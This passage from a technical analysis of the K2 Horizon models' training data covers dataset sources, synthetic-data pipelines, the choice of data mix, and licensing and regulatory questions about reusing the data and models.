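### Data that IFM does not redistribute

The K2 Team also trained on datasets from other organisations, which it names but does not redistribute. Their combined inventory is about 9.4 trillion tokens, without the multilingual text:

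| Source | Contents | Inventory (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-v2 and v2.1 | Web pages, rephrased text, questions and answers | 5,642 |
| RefineCode | Source code | 1,774 |
| Nemotron code datasets | Code from web pages and synthetic code | 1,126 |
| Nemotron instruction datasets | Instructions, conversations, reasoning | 627 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | Mathematical web pages | 133 |
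| Stack-Edu | Educational source code | 125 |

Nvidia made all the Nemotron datasets, which account for 80 percent of this inventory. K2 Horizon therefore relies heavily on data from Nvidia, whose own models the K2 Team classes as only open-weight.

*K2-Horizon* links to the Hugging Face pages for Nvidia's datasets and Stack-Edu, but gives no address for RefineCode. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to rebuild the corpus, because RefineCode supplies more than half of the source code. The K2 Team also used 57 million of RefineCode's Python files to create the tasks in Code-Reasoning.

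The Nemotron datasets can be downloaded, but the K2 Team filtered them before training K2 Horizon. It discarded every part of Nemotron-CC below medium-high quality and used only the higher-quality part of the mathematics dataset. It also removed answers by Llama and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, along with some non-English text, from the instruction datasets. To reproduce the training text, an outsider would have to repeat these steps and then the benchmark search, because Nvidia's copies may still contain the documents that the K2 Team deleted.

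The multilingual inventory adds 1.86 trillion tokens in 17 languages. French (753 billion) and Arabic (512 billion) make up two thirds of it, compared with 100 billion for Russian and 84 billion for Hindi. IFM doesn't redistribute any of this data, but much of it is available elsewhere. For 12 languages, the K2 Team used the best-rated tenth of FineWeb2, a collection of web text that anyone can download from Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page. For nine, it also used questions and answers that Nvidia had translated from English.

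The main French source is RedPajama. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2*, the announcement of the version with French web text, says that all the data are on Hugging Face and the processing scripts are on GitHub. That version has 30 trillion tokens in five languages and more than 40 quality ratings for filtering them. *K2-Horizon* gives the number of French documents, 645 million, but not the rule used to select them. An outsider could assemble a French corpus of similar size from the same source, but it would probably contain different documents.

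The Arabic corpus is harder to replace. Its 902 million documents come from a collection that researchers assembled for Jais, an earlier family of Arabic language models. Some of the sources, such as Wikipedia and the web datasets OSCAR and CC100, are public. The collection also includes books and news, and *K2-Horizon* gives no download location for the assembled corpus. Someone could combine the public parts with the Arabic portion of FineWeb2, but would not know how closely the result matched the original. The Hindi corpus has a milder version of the same problem, because the K2 Team compiled it from several large public collections and some smaller ones that it does not name.

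### Accounting for the 22 trillion tokens

The inventory figures alone do not show what the models read. For that one needs the mix. *K2-Horizon* gives exact shares for the candidate mix that the K2 Team chose, and says that the team then moved about four percentage points from web text to multilingual and mathematical data. Applying those shares to the 21.92 trillion tokens of pre-training gives a rough account for the four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B:

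| Kind of text | Share of the mix (percent) | Tokens seen (trillions) | Inventory (trillions) | Inventory in IFM's datasets (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 33 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Source code | 13 | 2.9 | 3.0 | none |
| Code reasoning | 12 | 2.5 | at least 1.9 | all |
| Mathematics | 15 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Instructions and conversations | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning, planning and other behaviours | 16 | 3.6 | at least 3.2 | all |
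| Multilingual | 7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | none |

In most rows the tokens seen roughly equal the inventory, which suggests that the models went through the data about once on average. Repetition may have varied within a row, since the K2 Team could have repeated its best web pages and skipped others.

If the team sampled its sources in proportion to their size within each kind of text, about 11 trillion of the training tokens, or half, would have come from the five published datasets. Another 9 trillion would have come from the third-party datasets, and 1.5 trillion would have been multilingual. RefineCode and the Arabic text account for about 2.1 trillion of the third-party and multilingual tokens, or a tenth of the whole corpus. This figure probably overstates how much cannot be downloaded, because the Arabic text includes some from FineWeb2 and Nvidia.

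The proportions should be similar for the flagship, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The K2 Team changed the flagship's data mix partway through training and chose the second mix so that the two combined would match the other models' data. But the flagship's training began before all the data pipelines were final, so some of its early text may differ from the published files. That could be why Code-Reasoning includes an earlier version of the solutions.

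The downloadable text does not come with the order in which the models were trained on it. For K2-65B, the researchers had published the exact sequence of training tokens. The K2 Team used two orders for the four K2 Horizon models that share a corpus, and the datasets record neither. The files are sorted by subset, and the TxT360-v2 page says users can combine the subsets with any weights they like.

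*K2-Horizon* explains how the team shuffled its web text. A program first sent each document at random to one of many temporary files, each small enough to fit in memory, and then shuffled each file separately. This puts the whole corpus in random order without loading it all at once. The program used fixed seeds, which are starting numbers that make it repeat the same random choices on every run. An outsider who found the seeds in the released code would still need identical input files and the same computing setup to recreate the order. Researchers can therefore train a new model on a similar mix, but they cannot tell from the datasets alone which documents the 7B model was training on when its loss suddenly jumped.

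## How the synthetic data were made

Language models wrote about 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pre-training tokens. The main teacher model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B supplied many of the mathematical solutions. The 10 trillion figure seems to cover only the team's own pipelines. According to *K2-Horizon*, about three quarters of the web text from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC is synthetic too, because Nvidia had models rephrase and translate pages and write questions about them. That would add roughly 4 trillion tokens, so models may have written nearly two thirds of the 22-trillion-token corpus.

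The K2 Team wanted more text in certain fields, as well as kinds of text that people rarely write down, such as long explicit reasoning. It expected models trained on such reasoning early to benefit more from reinforcement learning later. The main obstacle was repetition, since a model given the same request millions of times produces many near-copies. The team therefore put much of its design effort into varying the requests.

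### Mathematics

The 250 million problems came from permissively licensed public collections. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B each solved them, with settings that made the models reason at length before answering. The K2 Team joined each problem, the reasoning and the answer into one plain document and dropped any solution that did not finish within 15,500 tokens. This left 800 billion tokens from Qwen3 and 424 billion from GPT-OSS. With one solution per problem from each model, the documents average at least 3,200 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,700 for GPT-OSS.

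The team found that most of the problems with the longest reasoning involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its factors, so the length limit removed fewer deep problems than one might expect. These questions made up 4 percent of the collection but accounted for 59 percent of the Qwen3 solutions that ran over the limit and 70 percent of those from GPT-OSS.

The team found the style of model reasoning monotonous and often unnatural, so it had GPT-OSS rewrite the Qwen3 solutions. It used one prompt to produce educational text that teaches the concepts and methods in the solution, and another to produce a dialogue in one of five styles: a debate, an interview, joint problem solving, a teacher with a student, or two students. Nobody had checked the solutions, so a mistake in one could appear in the corpus up to three times, in the original and in both rewrites, unless GPT-OSS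 corrected it.

The tutoring sessions were meant to show how a solver responds to feedback. The team took the 8.1 million problems that had a reference answer and a GPT-OSS solution of more than 8,192 tokens, then removed the 4.5 million that mentioned prime or composite numbers. Two copies of GPT-OSS worked on each remaining problem:

1. The student copy saw only the problem and attempted a solution.
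2. The teacher copy, which also had the reference answer, judged the attempt.
3. If the attempt was wrong, the teacher asked a question that pointed towards the faulty step without revealing the answer, and the student tried again.
4. If it was right, the teacher explained why and ended the session.

For variety, the team gave some teachers a random profession, hobbies and location, and changed how much each copy reasoned. The team kept the student's reasoning in the final document and deleted the teacher's.

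Most of the 8.1 million dialogues contain little tutoring. The teacher accepted the first attempt in roughly 50 to 80 percent of them, and the median dialogue has a single student turn. Conversations were longer when the teacher did less reasoning. With a medium-effort student, they averaged 1.4 to 1.9 turns when the teacher was set to high effort and 3.3 when it was set to low effort. The K2 Team did not check whether the extra turns came from real student mistakes or from a careless teacher rejecting correct work. The dialogues total only 38 billion tokens, so this uncertainty matters more for studying tutoring than for the quality of the whole corpus.

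### Programming

The K2 Team had no large collection of programming problems, so it used GPT-OSS to generate them. Each task began with three random inputs. The first was a programming concept from a list of 1,304 implementations of standard algorithms and data structures, which the team took from two public code collections. The second was a snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, to suggest a setting and style. The third was a set of attributes that the team calls "diversity knobs".

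Because the team drew each attribute independently, the number of possible combinations is a product. Twelve on-off switches, such as whether to include starter code or examples of input and output, give 2¹² = 4,096 settings. Combining them with 90 application domains gives 368,640. The remaining attributes, including difficulty, framing and how precisely the task is specified, multiply this by about 136:

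4,096 × 90 × 136 ≈ 50 million sets of attributes

50.3 million × 1,304 concepts ≈ 66 billion combinations

The code snippets also add variety. The team went through 57 million Python files five times, requesting one task per file each time, and kept 259 million tasks. Three of the passes used fewer attributes and asked only for vaguely worded requests, so the range of possible tasks was narrower in those passes.

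GPT-OSS then wrote solutions to the tasks, each up to 32,000 tokens long. The median solution had 8,600 tokens, and 11 percent reached the limit before they were finished. Tasks from the two passes with all the attributes needed longer solutions, and IFM has published these tasks separately as "hard" subsets. The team also reproduced an existing method for turning code into exercises in which a model predicts a function's inputs or outputs, adding 23 billion tokens.

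Having 66 billion different prompts does not guarantee nearly as many different tasks, because some changes to a prompt, such as adding type hints, leave the underlying problem much the same. The 259 million tasks cover 1,304 concepts, or about 200,000 tasks per concept. The K2 Team reports that tasks on the same concept share on average only 1 percent of their 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words). This is good evidence against copied wording, but two differently worded tasks can still need the same algorithm. The teacher also repeated some wording despite the random attributes, ending 73 percent of the tasks with "Good luck!", a phrase the team deleted.

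### Texts grounded in web documents

Another pipeline produced 3.18 trillion tokens of essays, plans, analyses and other texts. The team started from questions on Quora and from Natural Questions, a public dataset of search queries. It had a model write five deeper follow-up questions for each one, which gave about six million questions.

For each question, a program called Search360 searched an index of 994 million web documents. It had split these into four billion passages of about 128 tokens and represented each passage as a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. It ranked documents by how many of their passages matched and returned the top eight in full. GPT-OSS then received the question, the documents and a template describing the text to write. The K2 Team kept the finished text but not GPT-OSS's reasoning.

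| Family | Examples | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Legal memorandum, lesson plan, documentary script | 207 | 630 |
| Reasoning | Counterfactuals, first principles, game theory | 502 | 1,324 |
| Planning | Risks, timelines, fixed budgets | 290 | 898 |
| Data science | System design, experiments, forecasting | 123 | 335 |

Most of the variety came from combining questions with templates. There were 58 genres in the general family and 47 modes of reasoning, so one question could lead to a legal memorandum, a lesson plan and a counterfactual argument. In a variant of the pipeline, the team also drew three of 22 attributes, such as mood, audience or education level. There are 1,540 ways to choose the three attributes, and each attribute has at least three possible values, which gives more than 41,000 combinations.

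The 1.12 billion texts are based on six million questions, an average of about 187 texts per question, so the subject matter is less varied than the number of documents suggests. The teacher works from retrieved pages, but *K2-Horizon* describes no later step that compares the finished text with those pages. Researchers therefore can't assume that the documents summarize their sources reliably.

### Compression as a measure of diversity

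Nobody can read a trillion tokens to see whether they are repetitive, so the K2 Team used file compression as a proxy. A compressor saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. The compression ratio is

original size / compressed size

and a higher ratio means more repetition. If 100 gigabytes shrink to 25, the ratio is 4. The team wrote its own compressor, WZIP, which can find repetitions that lie far apart, and measured how the ratio changed as it compressed more documents together. If new documents keep repeating old ones, the ratio climbs quickly.

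For ordinary web pages and code, the ratio rose slowly. An early version of the pipeline for reasoning texts, without search or random attributes, produced text that was clearly more repetitive than natural text. The final version nearly matched the natural trend. The team used this measure throughout development, which is a sensible way to catch a pipeline that has started to repeat a few patterns.

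The compression test can't detect repeated ideas. A thousand proofs of the same theorem in different words would still count as diverse. The team published this comparison only for the reasoning texts. The mathematics data might be more repetitive, since they contain templated problems and several versions of the same solutions. The files are public, so anyone can run a similar test on them with an ordinary compressor, though it may miss some of the distant repetitions that WZIP finds.

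### The argument for leaving mistakes in

The K2 Team removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished answers, stray formatting markers and endless loops. It did not compare most of the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. One exception was writing tasks with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, where the team used a program to test each response and kept only those that met every requirement.

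Its argument for accepting unchecked answers is that a document with a wrong answer can still be useful in pre-training. The model learns to predict each token in the document, and the loss is the average over all of them. If a long solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", then "5" is a bad training target, but the tokens around it can still teach notation, techniques and valid steps. In a solution of 3,200 tokens, a wrong answer of five tokens would make up 0.16 percent of the targets, and discarding the document would lose the other 99.84 percent as well. Strict checking would also tend to remove hard problems, on which the teachers fail most often, and so make the data less varied.

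This argument is persuasive if mistakes stay small, but many do not. A sign error in the third line may make every later number wrong. The later steps can still follow correctly from the false line, but training on them also gives the model practice in continuing past a mistake. Counting wrong tokens also understates their influence, because tokens to which the model assigned a low probability affect training more strongly. A wrong token with a probability of 1 percent has a loss of 4.6, about five times the flagship's average near the middle of pre-training.

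Whether the mistakes are random matters more. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem correctly 70 percent of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common one, and a model trained on all the solutions will learn to prefer it. But if the teacher makes the same mistake 70 percent of the time, the model will learn the mistake. K2 Horizon's data are somewhat exposed to this problem because they rely on very few teachers. Most of the mathematics problems also come from templates, so an error in handling one template could recur thousands of times.

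The K2 Team points to the models' strong results on mathematics benchmarks. These results show that a model can do well after training on unverified solutions, but they don't show whether it would have done better with verified ones. *K2-Horizon* reports no controlled comparison in its account of the pre-training data.

The team's experience with agent data supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Its early mid-training data contained calls to tools that were never declared in the conversation, and tool descriptions that misstated the allowed inputs. Models trained on this data often invented tool calls. These were format errors rather than wrong answers, but they show that a model can learn an error if enough examples share it. The team responded by adding strict automatic checks on the format and behaviour of every agent conversation.

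The team also did more to limit wrong answers than its argument seems to require. When it made coding tasks without checking the solutions, it gave more hints for larger changes so that the teacher would fail less often. It also ended fine-tuning with only correct examples. It did verify results in reinforcement learning, where the argument does not apply. There, a single score determines whether the update makes a whole attempt more or less likely, so a wrong score mislabels every token in the attempt.

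A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different selections from the same set of solutions:

- all solutions, right and wrong
- only solutions with correct final answers
- a random selection with the same number of tokens and the same mix of difficulty as the correct ones

Comparing the second model with the third would isolate the effect of correctness. Comparing the first with the second would show whether the extra volume and variety make up for the errors. Researchers can build these selections from the published mathematics data, at least for problems whose answers a program can compute, such as those about prime numbers. They could also count how often the teachers give the same wrong answer to similar problems. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would be worthwhile, since the best data for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

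### Choosing the data mix

The K2 Team compared three candidate mixes to decide how much of each kind of text to use. One had more web text, one had more mathematics, and an "SFT-heavy" one had more instructions and conversations. Training a large model on each would have cost too much, so the team predicted the results in two stages.

In the first stage, the team trained 33 small models of 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on each candidate mix, using up to 59 billion tokens. It measured their loss on several sets of held-out text in bits per byte, which is the loss per token in bits divided by the average number of bytes per token. This unit makes models with different vocabularies comparable. For example, a loss of 0.88 nats (about 1.27 bits) per token, with four bytes per token, is about 0.32 bits per byte. For each mix and each set of text, the team fitted a scaling law, a formula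 that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. It then used the formulas to estimate the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters after 20 trillion tokens.

The second stage turned losses into benchmark scores. For each of 13 benchmarks the team fitted a linear formula:

score = w₀ + w₁L₁ + … + w₁₀L₁₀ + w₁₁L_answer

Here L₁ to L₁₀ are the losses on ten sets of text, and L_answer is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answers to the benchmark's questions. The fitting method sets many of the weights w to zero, so the formulas use only the most informative losses. The team fitted these formulas on checkpoints from earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of which used the three candidate mixes.

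| Mix | Web text (percent) | Mathematics (percent) | Instructions and conversations (percent) | Average score, 1.5B, measured | Average score, 7.0B, predicted | Average score, 31.2B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 36.6 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | 24.5 | 23.9 | 8.6 | between the other two | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| SFT-heavy | 23.0 | 20.0 | 13.1 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

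The SFT-heavy mix was the best in the 1.5B runs at every checkpoint the team evaluated, but the method predicted it would be the worst at larger scales. The team followed the prediction, chose the web-heavy mix and adjusted it slightly. It trained only this mix at full scale, so nobody has observed the predicted reversal.

The prediction is a long extrapolation. The largest target had about 20 times as many parameters as any model used to fit the scaling laws, and about 340 times as many training tokens. The K2 Team explains the reversal by saying that instructions and mathematics help small models quickly and then stop helping, whereas web text helps more as models grow. But size does not explain the predicted numbers well, because the web-heavy mix's lead over the SFT-heavy one barely grows, from 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters to 2.3 at 31.2 billion. Nearly all of the reversal happens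 between the measured 1.5B runs and the smallest predicted model. The much longer training could account for it, because the models may exhaust what they can learn from instructions, but so could a systematic error in the method. Comparing predicted scores for the 1.5B runs with the measured ones would help distinguish these explanations.

The label "web-heavy" can mislead, because the web category includes Nvidia's rephrased pages and generated questions, which make up over half of the category's available tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether text written by people is better than synthetic text.

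The choice of mix may not have mattered much. The predicted gap between the best and worst mix at 31.2 billion parameters is about two points, and the team believes it gained more from adding new and varied data than from adjusting the proportions.

### Pipelines in place of the later data

Outsiders can check most of these claims about pre-training against published text, but for mid-training and post-training they mostly have to work from the pipelines. The unpublished collection has 106 million documents and agent trajectories with 1.17 trillion tokens. About three quarters of the trajectories came from the team's own pipelines. Much of the rest should be easier to recover, because the team accepted 16.6 million examples from 30 public datasets. Over 90 percent of these examples were from Nvidia.

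The pipeline for pull requests shows what regenerating the other data would involve. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, usually with a description and comments from other developers. The K2 Team turned these into training text as follows:

1. It collected events from GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and grouped them by pull request.
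2. It kept changes that a project had accepted into its main version, that affected one to fifteen files, and that had a written description. It excluded routine updates of version numbers.
3. It fetched the files as they were before the change, along with the change itself.
4. A language model labelled each pull request by technical field, type of change and the kind of reasoning it required.
5. Other models used the results to write training documents and coding tasks.

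In one branch of the last step, the team gave about 21 million pull requests to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. For each one, the model generated a task description, an invented account of the developer's reasoning before each edit, and a closing summary. A program then inserted this prose between the original files and edits, leaving the code unchanged. The resulting 14.6 million documents contain 181 billion tokens.

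In another branch, GPT-OSS rewrote each pull request as an assignment, and Qwen3.5 tried to complete it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment containing the project as it was before the change. There, Qwen3.5 could read files, edit code and run tests. This produced 2.3 million trajectories, or records of these attempts, totaling 70 billion tokens.

IFM has released the programs for collecting, labelling and rewriting pull requests. To rerun the pipeline, an outsider would also need the GitHub data, both teacher models, enough hardware to run them, and a system that can manage a very large number of sandboxes. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so generating 70 billion tokens with a model that has 17 billion active parameters takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the flagship. The actual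 total would be higher, because agents reread earlier text and some attempts fail. For many research groups, the sandboxes and the engineering may be harder to provide than the computation.

Some of the output would match the original closely. The archive and the selection rules should produce mostly the same pull requests, and the real code inside the documents would be the same wherever the projects are still available. The labels should be similar, because the team set the model to produce its most likely output each time. But projects disappear or become private, and new versions of software packages can make old tests fail.

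The generated prose and the agent trajectories would differ much more. The teacher samples its words at random, and the pipeline also picks the style and level of detail at random for each pull request. Small differences accumulate in agent work, because a model that runs a different command early on gets different output and may end up editing different files. Using another version of the teacher would change the results further. Researchers can keep the exact weights of an open-weight teacher, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only online.

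Other pipelines depend even more on external websites and services. To produce 45,000 browser trajectories, a model carried out tasks on live public websites, many of which will have changed by the time anyone repeats the work. Several pipelines used a commercial search service, making about five million requests in total.

The team changed the pipelines while using them. The program that checks agent conversations became stricter over time, and from the fourth mid-training stage the team used a more varied version of its coding trajectories. The released code may therefore produce cleaner data than the models saw in earlier stages. Reconstructing the data exactly would require each stage's program versions, random settings and list of accepted documents.

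A rerun is probably good enough for training another coding model or for finding out how a particular prompt or filter affects the results. It is harder to judge how closely the new data resemble the old, because IFM has not published the originals. One could check indirectly by measuring the loss of a released mid-training checkpoint on the regenerated text and comparing it with the loss in IFM's logs. A large difference would suggest that the rerun had missed something, although quite different documents could produce the same loss.

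## The licences and what they cover

IFM has published K2 Horizon under two standard licences, both of which allow commercial use. *K2-Horizon* lists the models and datasets under Apache 2.0, a software licence, except for the web corpus TxT360-v2, which is under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), a licence for creative work such as text and images. These terms settle most questions for people who use the models, but leave more open for people who want to republish the data, because IFM can license only the rights it holds, and it did not write the web pages in TxT360-v2.

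### The terms in September and November

| Material | IFM's announcement, September | Technical report, November |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Code | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned |
| TxT360-v2 | "Applicable" licences, such as ODC-BY | CC BY 4.0 |
| The other four datasets | "Applicable" licences, such as ODC-BY | Apache 2.0 |

ODC-BY is the Open Data Commons Attribution License, a licence for databases. Under the November terms, none of the five datasets uses it. IFM may have been thinking of the predecessor corpus, *TxT360*, which was under ODC-BY. The datasets' own pages match the November terms: TxT360-v2's page lists CC BY 4.0, while the Pretrain-Behaviors page and IFM's SFT-Reasoning page list Apache 2.0. There was never any disagreement about the models' licence. KIberblick checked all six model cards the day after launch and found Apache 2.0 on each.

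The code's licence is less clear. MBZUAI also put the code under Apache 2.0 in September, but the licence line in *K2-Horizon* omits it, probably by oversight. A blanket statement could not cover every repository anyway, because some contain other people's work. For example, IFM's version of llama.cpp builds on a project under the MIT licence, which requires anyone who passes on a copy to keep that project's copyright notice. The licence file in each repository is a more reliable guide for anyone who wants to reuse the code.

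### What the licences grant and require

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the material. Its conditions apply only to people who pass on copies, who must include the licence text, keep existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. They can put their own changes under different terms or keep them secret.

Under Apache 2.0, each contributor also gives users a free licence to any of its patents that using its contribution would otherwise infringe. If IFM held a patent on Mixture-of-Value Attention, the routing method in the 36B-A4B, IFM could not enforce it against someone for running that model. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the released work infringes a patent, loses this patent licence but keeps the permission to copy. Apache 2.0 does not allow use of IFM's trademarks except to say where the work came from, and it gives no warranty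 that the work is free of other people's rights.

CC BY 4.0 grants similar freedoms but requires a little more credit. Anyone who shares the material must name its creator, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. They must not add legal terms or technical locks that stop recipients from exercising the same freedoms. The licence does not cover patents, which hardly matter for a collection of web pages, or privacy rights. Privacy matters here because web pages contain information about people, and the K2 Team's automatic removal of personal details will have missed some.

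### The collection, the synthetic text and the web pages

Several kinds of rights, with different owners, can apply to one dataset. IFM's claim is to the collection, meaning how it chose, filtered and arranged the documents. That claim may be weak. US law protects a collection only to the extent that its selection or arrangement is original. The EU has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to make, but it covers only makers based in the European Economic Area, and MBZUAI is in Abu Dhabi. A weak claim does not harm users, because IFM has given them permission either way.

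Language models wrote most of the text in the four Apache-licensed datasets, and such text may have no copyright in many countries. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the result. British law, however, protects some works that have no human author. For most of the synthetic text, Apache 2.0 is therefore best understood as IFM's assurance that it will not object, whatever rights it turns out to have.

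Synthetic text can contain someone else's writing. GPT-OSS based most of Pretrain-Behaviors on retrieved web documents, some of them from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-v2.1, which IFM does not redistribute. If GPT-OSS copied a paragraph, the original author keeps the copyright in it. The tasks in Code-Reasoning could also contain copied material, because they are based on snippets of real Python code. *K2-Horizon* reports how much the synthetic texts repeat one another, but not how much they repeat their sources. Researchers could measure this for code by comparing the tasks with RefineCode, if they can obtain it.

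The problem is clearest in TxT360-v2, which is mostly copied web pages. It includes career advice from the job site Indeed, a critic's article about the film *Contagion*, and a paper's abstract from the website of the publisher Springer. CC BY 4.0 expressly covers only the rights the licensor has authority to license, so it gives nobody permission to republish the *Contagion* article. ODC-BY would have made this more obvious because it applies to the database, not its individual contents.

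Some pages have open licences of their own. For example, TxT360-v2 contains an article about Ireland from a wiki on Wikia (now Fandom), whose wikis normally use CC BY-SA. That licence requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. IFM's choice of CC BY for the collection does not remove this requirement.

It is also unclear what these conditions mean for a model trained on the pages. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* lists four difficulties with existing licences. The first is attribution, because nobody has established how a duty to give credit carries over from a document to a model. A developer can credit TxT360-v2 in one line, but crediting everyone who wrote its more than a billion pages is hardly feasible. The second difficulty is whether share-alike terms like those of CC BY-SA apply to a model's outputs.

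### A company that fine-tunes the 7B model

Apache 2.0 lets a company, for example, fine-tune the 7B model on its customer-service records, sell the result, and keep both the records and the new weights secret. If customers only use the model over the internet, the company isn't distributing a copy, so it doesn't have to include any notices. If it ships the weights in a product, it has to include the licence, keep IFM's notices and mark the files it changed.

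DreamFoundries' *K2 Horizon 7B MLX 6-bit*, a compressed version for Apple computers, is a simple example of redistribution. Its page describes the conversion, credits IFM with the original model and lists Apache 2.0 as the licence.

The remaining risk comes from the training text. If the model repeats a long passage from a copyrighted page, the author could make a claim against the company, and IFM's licence offers no protection. Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can be an illegal copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics which OpenAI's models had memorised counted as copies inside those models. In the same month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Nearly all large models carry this risk because they learn from web pages, but rights holders can search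 much of K2 Horizon's training text for their own work. This makes a claim easier to prove, but it lets the company check a suspicious output against the text.

### A researcher who republishes part of TxT360-v2

A researcher who extracts the medical pages from TxT360-v2 and posts them as a new dataset can satisfy CC BY 4.0 by crediting IFM, linking to the licence and describing the filter. But the researcher is also publishing copies of other people's pages, and IFM's licence does not authorise that.

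EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining. One lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access, and the other lets anyone do so unless the rights holder has objected. Both cover the copies needed for the analysis, but not publishing those copies. In the United States, a researcher would have to rely on fair use, which depends on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. A ruling that training is fair use would not automatically extend to distributing the texts.

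Publishing the filter and a list of the selected records is safer than publishing a copy of the pages. Other researchers can use the web addresses in the records to pick out the same pages from IFM's copy. If IFM deletes a page after a complaint, the page also disappears from the derived dataset, whereas a separate copy would stay online. But the derived dataset may shrink over time, which would make old experiments harder to repeat exactly.

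### A developer who trains a rival model on the synthetic text

Some AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models. OpenAI has this rule for its online services, but not for GPT-OSS, whose weights it released under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-32B wrote nearly all of the synthetic text in IFM's datasets, so a rival developer can train on that text without breaking either model's licence. SFT-Reasoning is a small exception. Part of it comes from older conversations that GPT-OSS "mostly" answered, according to *K2-Horizon*, so other models wrote some of the answers.

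| Teacher model | Licence of the weights | Condition on training other models with its output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | None |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MIT | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | MIT with an added clause | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen licence | Documentation must credit Qwen |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Llama community licence | Name of the new model must begin with "Llama" |

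The K2 Team used Qwen3.5, DeepSeek and Kimi for later training stages, and IFM has not published the data from those stages. The models' terms matter mainly to someone who reruns those pipelines. Kimi K2.5's licence has an added clause that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. During fine-tuning, the team relied more on K2.5's successor, Kimi K3. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, writes its own licences, so a developer should read K3's before generating data with it. Someone who uses a model through a paid online service also accepts that service's terms, which may forbid what the licence of the weights allows.

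The last two rows of the table probably explain why the K2 Team removed the Llama and Qwen2.5-72B answers from Nvidia's instruction datasets. *K2-Horizon* gives no reason for the removal. Had the team kept the Llama answers, it might have had to call its models "Llama K2 Horizon". Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but gave the 72B its own licence, which would explain why the team removed only the answers from that size. Quality is an unlikely reason, because the team removed the largest model's answers and kept those of smaller ones.

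### Disclosure duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they trained it. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, a month before K2 Horizon came out. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

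Open-source models get a partial exemption. If the licence allows use, modification and redistribution, and the weights and architecture are public, the developer doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Two duties remain:

- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect objections to text and data mining
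- a public summary of the training content, on a form that the Commission published in July 2025

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate, pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning the flagship took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of that threshold. The Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, but generating 10 trillion tokens with GPT-OSS, which uses about five billion parameters per token, would add only 0.1 × 10²⁴. The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The 0.9B model took about 3 × 10²², so it may not be subject to these duties at all, while the other five models exceed the threshold.

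The summary should be easy for IFM to write because the K2 Team has already disclosed most of what the form requires: the names of large public datasets, a description of other sources, and the models that generated synthetic data. The form covers every training stage, which the K2 Team's wording of "fully open" does not, so IFM also has to describe the mid-training and fine-tuning data, though it does not have to publish them. *K2-Horizon* lists neither a summary on the Commission's form nor a copyright policy among the released items, and a long technical report does not replace them.

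The copyright policy is harder. Many websites began to block AI crawlers in 2023, but TxT360-v2 contains pages that Common Crawl collected as early as 2017. The corpus may therefore include pages from sites that objected long after the crawl. IFM could argue that no objection existed when Common Crawl copied the page, while the site's owner could reply that one did when IFM made its own copy years later. The Act does not resolve which copy matters for this purpose.

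These rules are unlikely to affect the company that fine-tunes the 7B. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a model developer's responsibilities only if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. For the 7B, that threshold is roughly eight trillion tokens of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about one eight-thousandth of that computation.

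California is stricter on this point. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data if they offer the system to Californians. They must disclose, among other things, whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic text. The law has no exemption for open-source models, and it treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new release. A small company that adapts the 7B for the Californian public may therefore have to publish a summary that EU law would not require of it.

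## The intermediate checkpoints

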